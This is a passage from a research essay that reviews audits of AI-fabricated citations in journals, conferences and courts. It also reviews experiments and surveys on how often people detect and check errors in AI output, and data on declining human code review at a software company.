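The share is lower still in journal review. Of the hallucinated references that Zhao and colleagues followed from bioRxiv, 14.7% disappeared before publication. This figure could overstate what reviewers and editors caught, because an author who cuts a paragraph for length may remove a false reference without knowing it. It could also understate what they caught, because the sample included only preprints that a journal went on to publish, and so would miss any paper that an editor rejected because of its references.

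Topaz's team made a different comparison in July 2026, which Business News This Week also reports. They found 37.2 fabricated references per 10,000 on medRxiv, a preprint server for medicine, and 16.4 per 10,000 in peer-reviewed articles, or 56% fewer. The two groups contained different papers, so the published ones may have been written more carefully. But if journals remove fabricated references mainly by rejecting the papers that contain them, 14.7% and 56% could both be right.

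A journal's standing is a poor guide to how well it checks references. When Zhao and colleagues ranked biomedical journals by impact, the bottom tenth had the highest rate of hallucinated references and the top tenth the lowest, but the rates in between showed no clear pattern. The number of authors seems to matter more. Papers by one author or a small team had much higher rates, perhaps because co-authors catch one another's errors or because people who work alone rely more on AI. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

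At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, though some were only weeks old. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, argued in a commentary published with the audit that such papers should be retracted, partly because this might make authors check more carefully. Topaz would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on the fabricated references, and correct it otherwise. Editors can't use his audit to identify which papers to retract on that basis, because it doesn't distinguish references that support the main result from those that only provide background in the introduction.

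### Fabricated citations at NeurIPS 2025

GPTZero found the 100 citations that Ansari classified by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. Its software flagged citations it could not confirm through a web search, academic databases or the links provided, and its staff then checked each one. The 53 affected papers are about 1 in 91 of those scanned, a much higher rate than in either of the Columbia audits. GPTZero also checked references without identifiers, which may account for some of the difference.

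Ansari classed 66 of the citations as "total fabrication", meaning that nothing in them corresponds to a real work. Searching for the title should expose nearly all of these. Another 31 had wrong details or an identifier belonging to another work, two contained unfilled placeholders, and one attributed a plausible but nonexistent title to a researcher who had written on that subject.

He also emphasizes that all 100 citations combined more than one kind of deception. His coding procedure guaranteed this result, because he gave every citation a primary and a secondary label.

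It isn't clear that anyone had asked the reviewers to check references. Ansari concludes that citation checking is not part of the standard reviewer workflow, but he infers this from the errors that got through, particularly the placeholders, not from the instructions reviewers received. GPTZero's scan of submissions to ICLR 2026, another AI conference, also suggests that reviewers were not checking references. It found more than 50 hallucinations in papers still under review, and reviewers had given some of these papers an average score of 8 out of 10.

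### The count of court cases

Nobody has audited court filings on this scale. The closest thing to such an audit is Charlotin's database, which listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill (2026).

A case normally enters the database when a court finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated content. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgement call. He leaves out false citations unrelated to AI. As *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* points out, the database is crowd-sourced, so it can't be complete.

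Each entry therefore records a fabrication that got past the filer's own checks before someone else, usually the judge or the opponent, caught it. The entries do not include fabrications that nobody noticed in court, or those that a court dealt with informally and never mentioned in a decision.

Many of the filings came from people without lawyers, so no professional was responsible for checking them. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites a LawDistrict analysis in which 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. In Canada the share is 83%, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). If the American share still holds, lawyers account for roughly 600 of the 1,492 cases.

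The trend is less clear than the growing total suggests. American courts dealt with 574 cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research by a legal scholar showing that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if cases peaked early in the year. A separate Canadian count was still rising, with 146 decisions by late September against 104 in all of 2025. The database can also keep growing while new cases become rarer, because contributors can add old decisions at any time. Fewer cases could mean that lawyers check more, models hallucinate less, or judges have stopped writing about the problem.

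### Whether these counts show that review fails

The audits show that expert reading, as journals and conferences now organise it, lets through fabricated references that a title search would expose. Most of the reviewers had probably never looked, so in the terms used for the case records, these look mostly like checks that nobody made. The *Lancet* team notes that even before chatbots, about one reference in four in medical journals contained some error, which they take as confirmation that verifying references is not standard in peer review. This is not enough to conclude that peer review doesn't work, because the audits provide little evidence of how well reviewers would do if an editor asked them to verify the references.

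The counts also mainly cover fabricated references, the error that software finds most easily. Zhao and colleagues think it is more common for a real paper to be cited for a claim it doesn't make, but they have no way to count these cases. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are "low-hanging fruit" compared with AI citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Court records give some idea of what the audits miss, because a judge or an opposing lawyer often reads the cited decision. Of 3,609 errors in LawDistrict's analysis, 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. An audit that searched only for titles would have missed nearly half of them. The proportions in science could be quite different, and reviewers might be better at spotting a misused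 paper in their own field than a nonexistent one.

How much of the rise is due to AI must partly be inferred. The *Lancet* team argues from timing. Language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so AI-assisted papers should appear in numbers from mid-2024, when the sharpest rise began. But ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so a 200-day delay would put the first such papers in June 2023, and the rate stayed flat for the rest of that year. The timing fits only if researchers took until about the end of 2023 to start using chatbots for references on a large scale. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the team does not rule out other causes, such as more paper-mill activity or changes in indexing.

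Zhao and colleagues have better evidence on this point because their data begin before ChatGPT. They also estimated from the wording of arXiv abstracts how much authors had used AI. Papers with stronger signs of AI writing had more hallucinated references, as did subfields where AI writing was more common (a correlation of 0.44). They suggest that the delay in the rise until 2024 reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which gather citations automatically. That is possible, but search made invented references rarer in the tests described earlier, so these tools could explain the rise only if people used them for many more citations. I think AI is the main cause of the rise. The audits don't show how much of it comes from careless authors and how much from paper mills. Better checking by authors would help only with the part that comes from careless authors.

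These counts include almost none of the errors that were caught before publication. Topaz began his audit after he nearly published a paper with a false citation that an AI tool had inserted while polishing the text. He had checked all the citations himself. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the false one passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it. Taylor & Francis, a large academic publisher, told Retraction Watch that it sends articles with doubtful references back to their authors, but gave no numbers.

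Like the case records, audits of published work omit the errors caught beforehand, so they can't show what share of errors checkers catch. One affected paper in 277 could mean that journals caught nothing, or that one submission in 28 was affected and journals caught 90% of those. The tenfold rise since 2023 doesn't reveal the share either, because it would occur at any constant catch rate if authors submitted ten times as many affected papers. To measure that share, some researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and sent them to reviewers.

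## Experiments on how many errors human reviewers find

In a trial reported in 1997, Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted and, with its authors' permission, added eight weaknesses. They sent this version to 420 of the journal's reviewers and received 221 reports. According to the summary in Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, the median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five.

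Godlee varied whether reviewers could see who had written the paper and whether they had to sign their reports. Neither condition had a significant effect on how many errors they found. Another group received the paper in the journal's usual way, without knowing they were in a study, and their results did not differ significantly either. This is some reassurance that reviewers don't behave very differently when they know researchers are watching. But each group returned only about 44 reports, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

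### Which errors reviewers find, and whether training helps

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger trial at the *BMJ*, in which 609 reviewers agreed to take part. The researchers disguised three published reports of randomised trials and inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each. Reviewers who stayed in the study assessed all three papers, several months apart.

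The catch rates were close to Godlee's. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis, reports that reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. They most often noticed biased randomisation, meaning that something other than chance influenced who went into which group. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject.

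A reviewer can miss most of the errors in a paper and still make the right recommendation. Between 76% and 92% of each group correctly recommended rejecting the second paper, and Schroter and colleagues suspect that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough errors to justify rejection. Stopping early is reasonable when advising an editor, but it works badly when the review is meant to find errors for correction. An author who is told about three of nine errors will fix those three and release the work with the other six.

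*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an older test in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results in a fictitious manuscript failed to support its conclusions. Those reviewers didn't have to find and read another paper, since the manuscript contained both the results and the conclusions.

Perhaps people would do better if someone told them exactly what to look for. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 readers, from medical students to professors, to search the tables and figures of one published article for statements that could not both be true. The article contained 39 such discrepancies, none of them planted. For instance, one percentage in a group of 200 patients was 18.1%, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5%. Elsewhere, a value fell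 from 1,546 to 1,539, and the table gave the change as 29.3 when it was 7. Checking these takes arithmetic and no medical knowledge. Yet 62% of the readers found nothing at all, and the average reader missed 95% of the discrepancies. (The researchers approached people in person and did not suggest how long to spend, so some of them may have given up quickly.)

Training slightly increased the number of major errors reviewers found. Between the first and second papers, Schroter and colleagues gave one group a full day of teaching and another a self-study package. In the second paper, the self-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the taught group 2.96, compared with 2.13 in the group without training. Six months later the trained reviewers were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for their starting performance. About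 four in five of those who took either form of training had expected their reviews to improve.

A Cochrane review pooled ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, although the trials varied a good deal.

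A more structured task may work better than general instruction. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a study of 119 researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial. Each completed a short online course and then used a tool based on a standard reporting checklist to judge whether a manuscript dealt adequately with nine items. On average, they classified 6.39 of the nine correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review process. Random guessing would average 4.5, so the usual process did not do much better than chance. The comparison somewhat favours the beginners, because they had to judge every item, while an ordinary reviewer may not have mentioned some of them. But that is probably also why such a tool helps. By contrast, Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist probably have little or no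 effect on how completely authors report their trials.

### Experts checking an AI's judgements

The reviewers in these trials read papers that people had written. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) instead reports a planted-error test of AI output. EduPanel is a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy, examples and pacing.

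Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten criteria without seeing the AI's opinion. In a second round they saw the AI's score and reasons for each criterion, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could change their own score. The instructions were to "verify, don't copy", with no mention that the researchers had moved some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The researchers discarded altered scores that were open to dispute or required outside knowledge to refute, which left 26 planted errors.

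If we count a low agreement rating as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors when the AI's score was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh, but with nine errors of one kind and 17 of the other, this difference could be chance.

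Dong and colleagues also point out that noticing an error rarely led an expert to change a rating. Experts revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was planted and 17% where it was correct. Leaving a rating unchanged is the right response when an expert has already given a sensible score and then sees a bad one from the AI. The harmful response is to move towards the planted score. Experts did this in only 17% of the revisions they made after seeing a planted score, which works out to about 11 of the 312 encounters with a planted error.

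So a missed error did little damage here, probably because the experts had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. The study had no group that saw the AI's scores from the start, so this explanation wasn't tested.

The checkers were also limited by their own knowledge. The narrator of a biology video about meiosis placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation in the first round, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI correctly flagged the mistake. If it had made the same mistake as the narrator, probably none of these experts would have caught it.

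The 44% is uncertain because a single researcher decided the right scores after reading the AI's comments, and the experts' own first-round scores agreed only moderately with one another. Whether a video's pacing deserves a 2 or a 4 is partly a matter of taste. Whether a reference is fabricated is a matter of fact, so a checker who looked it up should do much better than 44%, though one who only judged whether it seemed plausible might do worse.

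### What wrong advice does to professionals

Most people who check AI output at work begin with the output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues tested this situation with 27 radiologists. The radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms to a standard category after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

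| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings, right suggestion | Correct readings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped the radiologists only when the advice was wrong, and even then the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The table compares right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how they would have done with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an experiment with 223 health professionals that did include that comparison. Wrong AI advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy significantly below its level without advice, while correct advice raised it greatly.

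Automation bias would explain both results. Suppose a radiologist sees an on-screen suggestion that a mammogram is harmless. The radiologist looks at the image with that suggestion in mind, finds features that fit it, and moves on before reaching the one that doesn't. Without the suggestion, the radiologist would have had to search until reaching a conclusion. A related failure occurs when the software doesn't flag a problem and the reviewer, relying on it to do so, misses the problem too. In a document, the problem could be a missing study or a repealed statute.

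Following the machine is sometimes the right choice, which is one reason the habit is hard to break. If a radiologist is right 80% of the time alone and a tool is right 95% of the time, accepting every suggestion gives better results than ignoring the tool. The radiologist would do better still by overruling the tool only when it is wrong, but those cases are hard to recognise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an output is harder to check independently. If that holds for documents, checkers will rely on the model most for the claims that take the longest to verify.

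Neither experiment used a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that language models could strengthen the bias, because fluent, confident prose may make an answer seem more certain than it should. But it notes that the studies it found did not test this directly.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment with a language model, in which 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants worked either with GPT-4 or without AI. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, those with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results. The researchers chose another task that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong. Consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, and details in the notes changed the meaning of the spreadsheet's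 figures.

About 84% of consultants working without AI reached the right answer on that task, compared with 70% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to using it. The introduction may not have caused the further drop, but it didn't prevent mistakes. Graders also rated the AI users' recommendations as better argued, including the wrong ones. A manager who reviewed these recommendations for quality without checking the interview notes might well have preferred the worse answer.

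These figures describe a 2023 model. Current models would probably solve that case, but they fail on other tasks. Later work suggests that people's difficulty catching errors has lasted longer. Randazzo and colleagues studied the chat logs from the same experiment and found that when consultants challenged GPT-4's answer, it often gave more arguments for its original conclusion. Questioning the model to verify an answer can therefore leave someone more convinced of an error.

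A trial with physicians avoids the problem of outdated models, because the researchers wrote the errors into the advice themselves. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered the need to evaluate its advice critically. Both groups worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. One group received correct advice throughout, and the other received advice with errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%. Since the second group's advice was wrong in only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was presumably larger than the overall difference of about 12 percentage points.

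The harm seems to depend on how much the person already knows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a list of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the performance of less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model's answers were biased, so the less experienced physicians, who had the most to gain from the model, were also the least able to tell when it was wrong.

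Errors that a model makes naturally may be less harmful than planted ones. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical model from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses, often described them as mild, and found that the model corrected itself when they asked about one. Together, the cardiologists and the model made fewer errors overall. This result is more encouraging than those of the other trials, but the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they didn't notice.

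### Warnings, sources, stakes, time and rare errors

A general warning is easy to add, and most chatbots already carry one. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested whether it works. They showed 419 people answers that were either genuine or contained a minor or major hallucination, and warned half of them that the content might be inaccurate. The warning lowered people's ratings of the hallucinated answers without much effect on their ratings of the genuine ones, so it made them more discerning and not just more suspicious. But the participants saw the warning once, during a short task, and had nothing else to do. The Pinsent Masons associate described earlier sent the letter even though the program that invented the rule had repeatedly advised checking it. A warning that appears under every answer, right or wrong, gives readers no reason to check one answer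 more than another.

People also seem to dislike such warnings. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans, who reacted badly to general statements that AI makes mistakes and preferred guidance on checking the results. This finding is about people's preferences, not how many errors they catch. The paper also lists several remedies that other researchers have proposed, including warnings, displays of the model's reasoning and an interface that combines warning with verification, and says that they often improved measures such as error detection.

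Showing sources helps more directly, because the checker can compare the answer with them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a model whose answers were sometimes wrong. They varied whether the answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Participants relied less on wrong answers when they had sources, but explanations made them rely more on correct and incorrect answers alike. An explanation comes from the same model as the answer, so it can be wrong in the same way, whereas a source can contradict both.

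This is encouraging for tools that link each sentence to a passage, but the effect may not be the same for professional documents. A participant in such an experiment has one question to answer and perhaps two links to open, while a report may have 80 references, some behind paywalls. Links can also mislead, as the false NeurIPS citations with valid identifiers did. A link to the exact passage should help more than a link to a whole paper because it removes most of the searching, but Kim and colleagues did not compare the two.

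In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. But Godlee's reviewers did not find more weaknesses when they had to sign their reports.

These results are compatible if accountability works only when people expect someone to check what they are accountable for. When a reviewer signs a report, normally nobody counts the errors it fails to mention, whereas the flight students expected questions about their accuracy. Sign-off in most offices looks more like signing a review than like the flight students' situation. Neither experiment involved anything as serious as losing a licence or a client, so larger consequences could have larger effects. They could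 also push people to hide mistakes, which these designs would not detect.

Giving reviewers more time helps somewhat. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict students' results with the help of an AI and varied how many seconds they had for each decision. Participants rejected the AI's wrong predictions more often when they had more time. In the search for discrepancies by Cole and colleagues, readers who spent longer also found more, but the correlation was weak (0.22), and diligent readers may have been both slower and better at the task. The *BMJ* reviewers found about three of nine major errors, even though their reviews took nearly two hours on average. Removing a tight deadline probably prevents some errors from getting through, but extra hours of general reading have a limited effect if the reader isn't checking one thing against another.

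The rarity of errors may matter more than any of these. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did, although the tools were no harder to see. The usual explanation is that people learn from experience how long to keep searching, so after dozens of images without a tool they give up sooner, often before their eyes have reached the tool.

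It is uncertain whether the same holds for text, since looking up a reference differs from scanning a picture. But the mechanism should apply wherever the checker decides when to stop. A colleague who has verified 200 references and found every one correct has learned that checking is a waste of time. As models improve, that becomes more true on average, and the remaining errors become more likely to get through. The number of errors that reach readers could still fall, because there are fewer to begin with. If errors become ten times rarer and the miss rate rises from 7% to 30%, the number that reach readers falls by more than half.

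When errors are rare, a larger share of a checker's objections are also false alarms. In EduPanel, experts caught 44% of wrong scores and objected to 10% of correct ones. About a quarter of the scores in that comparison were wrong, so nearly 60% of the objections were justified. If only one score in 100 had been wrong, then at the same rates only about one in 24 of the experts' objections would have been justified. Writers who receive such a list soon stop taking it seriously, and a sensible checker who notices will raise fewer objections, withholding some that are justified.

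### From the experiment to the office

People are probably worse at checking at work than they were in these experiments. Participants were explicitly asked to assess the material, and in many cases were warned that it might be wrong. Godlee's comparison suggests that knowing about the study made little difference, but even her uninformed reviewers knew that an editor was waiting for their criticism. An analyst who receives a finished-looking summary has no such prompt. The error rates were also far higher than in most offices. The advice was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms and for half of the cases in one arm of the physicians' trial, so an attentive participant had many chances to become suspicious. Volunteers may also be better than average at checking. At the *BMJ*, reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those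 who continued.

Other features have the opposite effect. The *BMJ* reviewers were unpaid, knew that the papers were part of a study, and had no patient or client who would suffer from a missed error. Some discovered that the manuscripts came from published articles. A few of them assumed that the papers were therefore good, while others guessed that someone had tampered with them and looked harder. Dratsch's radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which encouraged them to trust the system, though several months of using a reliable chatbot have much the same effect.

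Planted errors also differ from the ones that models make. EduPanel kept only the errors that an expert could confirm from the video itself, which excluded those that require a search elsewhere. The *BMJ* errors concerned the design of medical trials, and finding them took judgement. Looking up a title takes none, so people who follow a procedure for checking references may catch more than 30% of the fabricated ones. Even a good reader may miss them without looking them up, since nothing in the experiments suggests that fabricated references look false. Catch rates depend on the kind of error and how it is checked, so a single figure for "human review" has little meaning.

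Participants in these experiments have all agreed to check, whereas at work people sometimes don't check at all. If a checker catches 44% of errors in the documents they check, but checks only half of the documents, the catch rate across all documents is 22%. Better tools and training can raise the 44%, but they don't help with documents that nobody opens, and the experiments cannot measure how many of those there are.

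## Surveys and workplace data on how much people check

Kelley and colleagues, who work at Google and the research arm of the Ad Council (an American non-profit that produces public-service advertising), surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. They asked people to describe in their own words whether they checked AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 usable answers, 669 (75%) described checking at least sometimes and 216 (24%) described checking rarely or never. Only 117 (13%) said they always checked.

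The 75% is a share of people who gave a usable answer, not of all Americans. Over a third of Americans either didn't use generative AI or barely knew what it was. The answers also don't separate personal use from work use.

About a quarter of the 890 (226 people) described comparing the output with another source, which is verification in the sense used here. They usually used search engines or other websites. Some opened the links the chatbot had given, a few put the same question to another chatbot, and others asked someone who knew the subject. Many respondents answered in only a few words, so the share who compare sources could be higher.

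Another 99 people (11%) said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues worry that people who check only then will miss hard-to-detect errors, which would include most fabricated references.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of them (59%). But critical thinking here included setting a goal and rewording a prompt as well as checking the output, so the share of tasks in which participants checked the output could be lower.

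In their written answers, 114 of the 319 described comparing output with outside sources. Only 23 described checking the sources that the AI itself had cited, which is the check that a report or court filing most needs. (Many of the tasks, such as writing an email or generating an image, had no citations to check, so the other 296 weren't all neglecting something.)

### Confidence in the AI

For each task, participants rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that the AI could do it. With each extra point, the odds that they reported critical thinking fell by about half (a log-odds coefficient of −0.69). For example, someone with a 75% chance of reporting it (odds of 3 to 1) would have a 60% chance if they were one point more confident in the AI. The odds rose with participants' confidence in their own abilities, by about 30% for each point of confidence in doing the task without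 AI and about 36% for each point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output.

This doesn't establish that confidence makes people careless, and Lee and colleagues don't claim it does. People may be confident in the AI on easy tasks, where there is less to think about. Carelessness could also keep people confident, because someone who rarely looks closely at the output will find few mistakes.

The sample was young, with 72% of participants under 35, and everyone read examples of critical thinking before answering. The examples may have helped them recognise critical thinking in their own work, or encouraged them to overstate how much of it they did.

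### Reasons for not checking

Lee and colleagues also counted what participants said had kept them from thinking critically or made it harder.

| Obstacle | Participants (of 319) |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI or reliance on it | 83 |
| Difficulty getting a better answer from the AI | 72 |
| Difficulty judging the answer, for example because they didn't know the subject | 58 |
| The task seemed trivial | 55 |
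| Lack of time | 44 |
| The output was only secondary to their goal | 14 |
| It wasn't part of their job | 11 |

These obstacles need different remedies. Training might correct misplaced trust, but it would do little to help the sales representative who told Lee and colleagues, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job". A reminder to check won't help someone who can't tell whether an answer is right.

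Kelley's respondents gave similar reasons. Some used AI only for entertainment or other things that didn't matter much. One trusted it because it had "access to the entire internet", although search-equipped models still get the details of references wrong. Another wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". That objection is partly reasonable, since thorough checking can use up much of the time the AI saved. A lawyer in Lee's survey found that ChatGPT tended to make up information that supported his argument, and that verifying it by hand took valuable time.

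Others checked at first and stopped once they trusted the results. The volunteers in the visual search experiments probably gave up early for a similar reason. If the people who stopped checking had only skimmed the early results, their trust may have been misplaced.

### Checking passed to a colleague

One of the 11 people who didn't regard critical thinking as part of their job used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns and left the checking to another part of the team. This can work well if they know that nobody has checked the text yet and have time to check it themselves.

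Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed another 1,534 for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, a study of what people expect of one another when they hand each other AI-assisted work. They point out that the effort a sender saves can become work for the recipient, and cite a survey of American desk workers in which 38% had received "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work that someone else has to sort out. Those workers estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. The figure is a guess from memory and can't include errors they didn't notice.

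Checking is often harder for the recipient than for the sender, who knows which passages the model wrote and what material it had to work from. Many of the Microsoft employees wanted AI to show its sources and its uncertainty so that they could catch its mistakes. One wanted summaries that made clear "whether a statement is fact-based or inferred". Even if the AI provides this information, the recipient doesn't see it when the sender pastes only the finished text into a document. The recipient may not even know that AI was involved, as happened to both supervisors at Pinsent Masons. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which workers didn't mention their AI use because they assumed that clients could recognise it, though the clients wanted to be told. Senders can also have reasons to hide it.

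A "please verify" label solves only part of this problem. An analyst might send a manager a market report containing 40 figures, with the note "AI-assisted, please verify". The analyst may think the manager will now check the figures, while the manager may take the note for a standard disclaimer and assume the analyst has already checked them. Each then relies on the other, and nobody compares the figures with the sources. If the manager forwards the report with the note still attached, the client is also asked to verify it.

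Even a manager who agrees to check the work can't tell from the label which figures came from the model or which ones the analyst has already checked. The analyst would help more by writing, "I compared the figures in sections 1 and 2 with the company's accounts, but nobody has checked section 3." The manager would still have to agree to check section 3 and find the time.

Saying that a human must remain responsible doesn't settle the matter either, because the example involves two people and the principle doesn't specify which one. When the Microsoft employees explained their views on a group of qualities that included taking ownership of the result, they said in 59% of the explanations about AI that accountability had to stay with people.

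### Review at a software company when output doubled

Software companies keep detailed records of who reviewed what, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

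By April 2026 the company's average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human commented fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout, humans approved about half of pull requests without comment. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

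Because the volume had tripled, people were still commenting on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11), if the percentages and the volumes refer to roughly the same months. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if each reviewer could read only a fairly fixed amount closely, and the company let the rest through with a lighter check or none.

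Overload and the company's later decision to let AI review and approve some changes automatically seem to explain the decline better than greater trust in AI-written code does. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review. After the June 2025 target, the AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments.

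Results from other software projects are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. A few prolific contributors whose AI-assisted changes often go unreviewed could produce that pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those from humans.

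These last two findings are compatible. If seven of ten pull requests receive no comments and the other three receive ten each, the average is three. Comment counts can also mislead if they include comments from bots, which wrote about half of all comments at He's company.

### Why code may not represent reports

Less human review did not visibly harm the company's code. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it drifted from 91% to 85%. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a slower one. Someone has to notice a fault before they can reverse the change that caused it. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old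 faults or new ones. (Developers were not disproportionately busy with fixes in the two weeks after merging AI-authored code, which is some reassurance.)

Even if code quality did hold up, the quality of reports might not. When a program calls a function that doesn't exist, it usually fails as soon as that part of the code runs. Developers can also write tests that run automatically after every change. A report that cites a nonexistent book reads just as smoothly as one that cites a real book, and Deloitte's report had been out for weeks before anyone raised the problem with the client. A consulting firm that cut human checking as far as this company did could lose its main protection against such errors without receiving more complaints than before.

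Some faults in code resemble those in reports. A program may calculate a figure wrongly without crashing, and nobody will complain unless someone knows what the figure should be. The measures He and colleagues used would probably miss many of these faults too.

### What "I check" can mean

The measured rate of checking depends heavily on what counts as a check. In Kelley's survey, 75% of people said they checked at least sometimes, but 25% described comparing the output with another source. At the software company, people reviewed 68% of pull requests by the end of the study but wrote a comment on only 21%. The two gaps are similar in size partly by coincidence, since the survey figures are shares of people and the company figures are shares of pull requests.

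The lower figures don't measure careful checking either. A reviewer may read every line, find nothing wrong and approve without comment, while another may comment on a variable's name and miss a serious fault.

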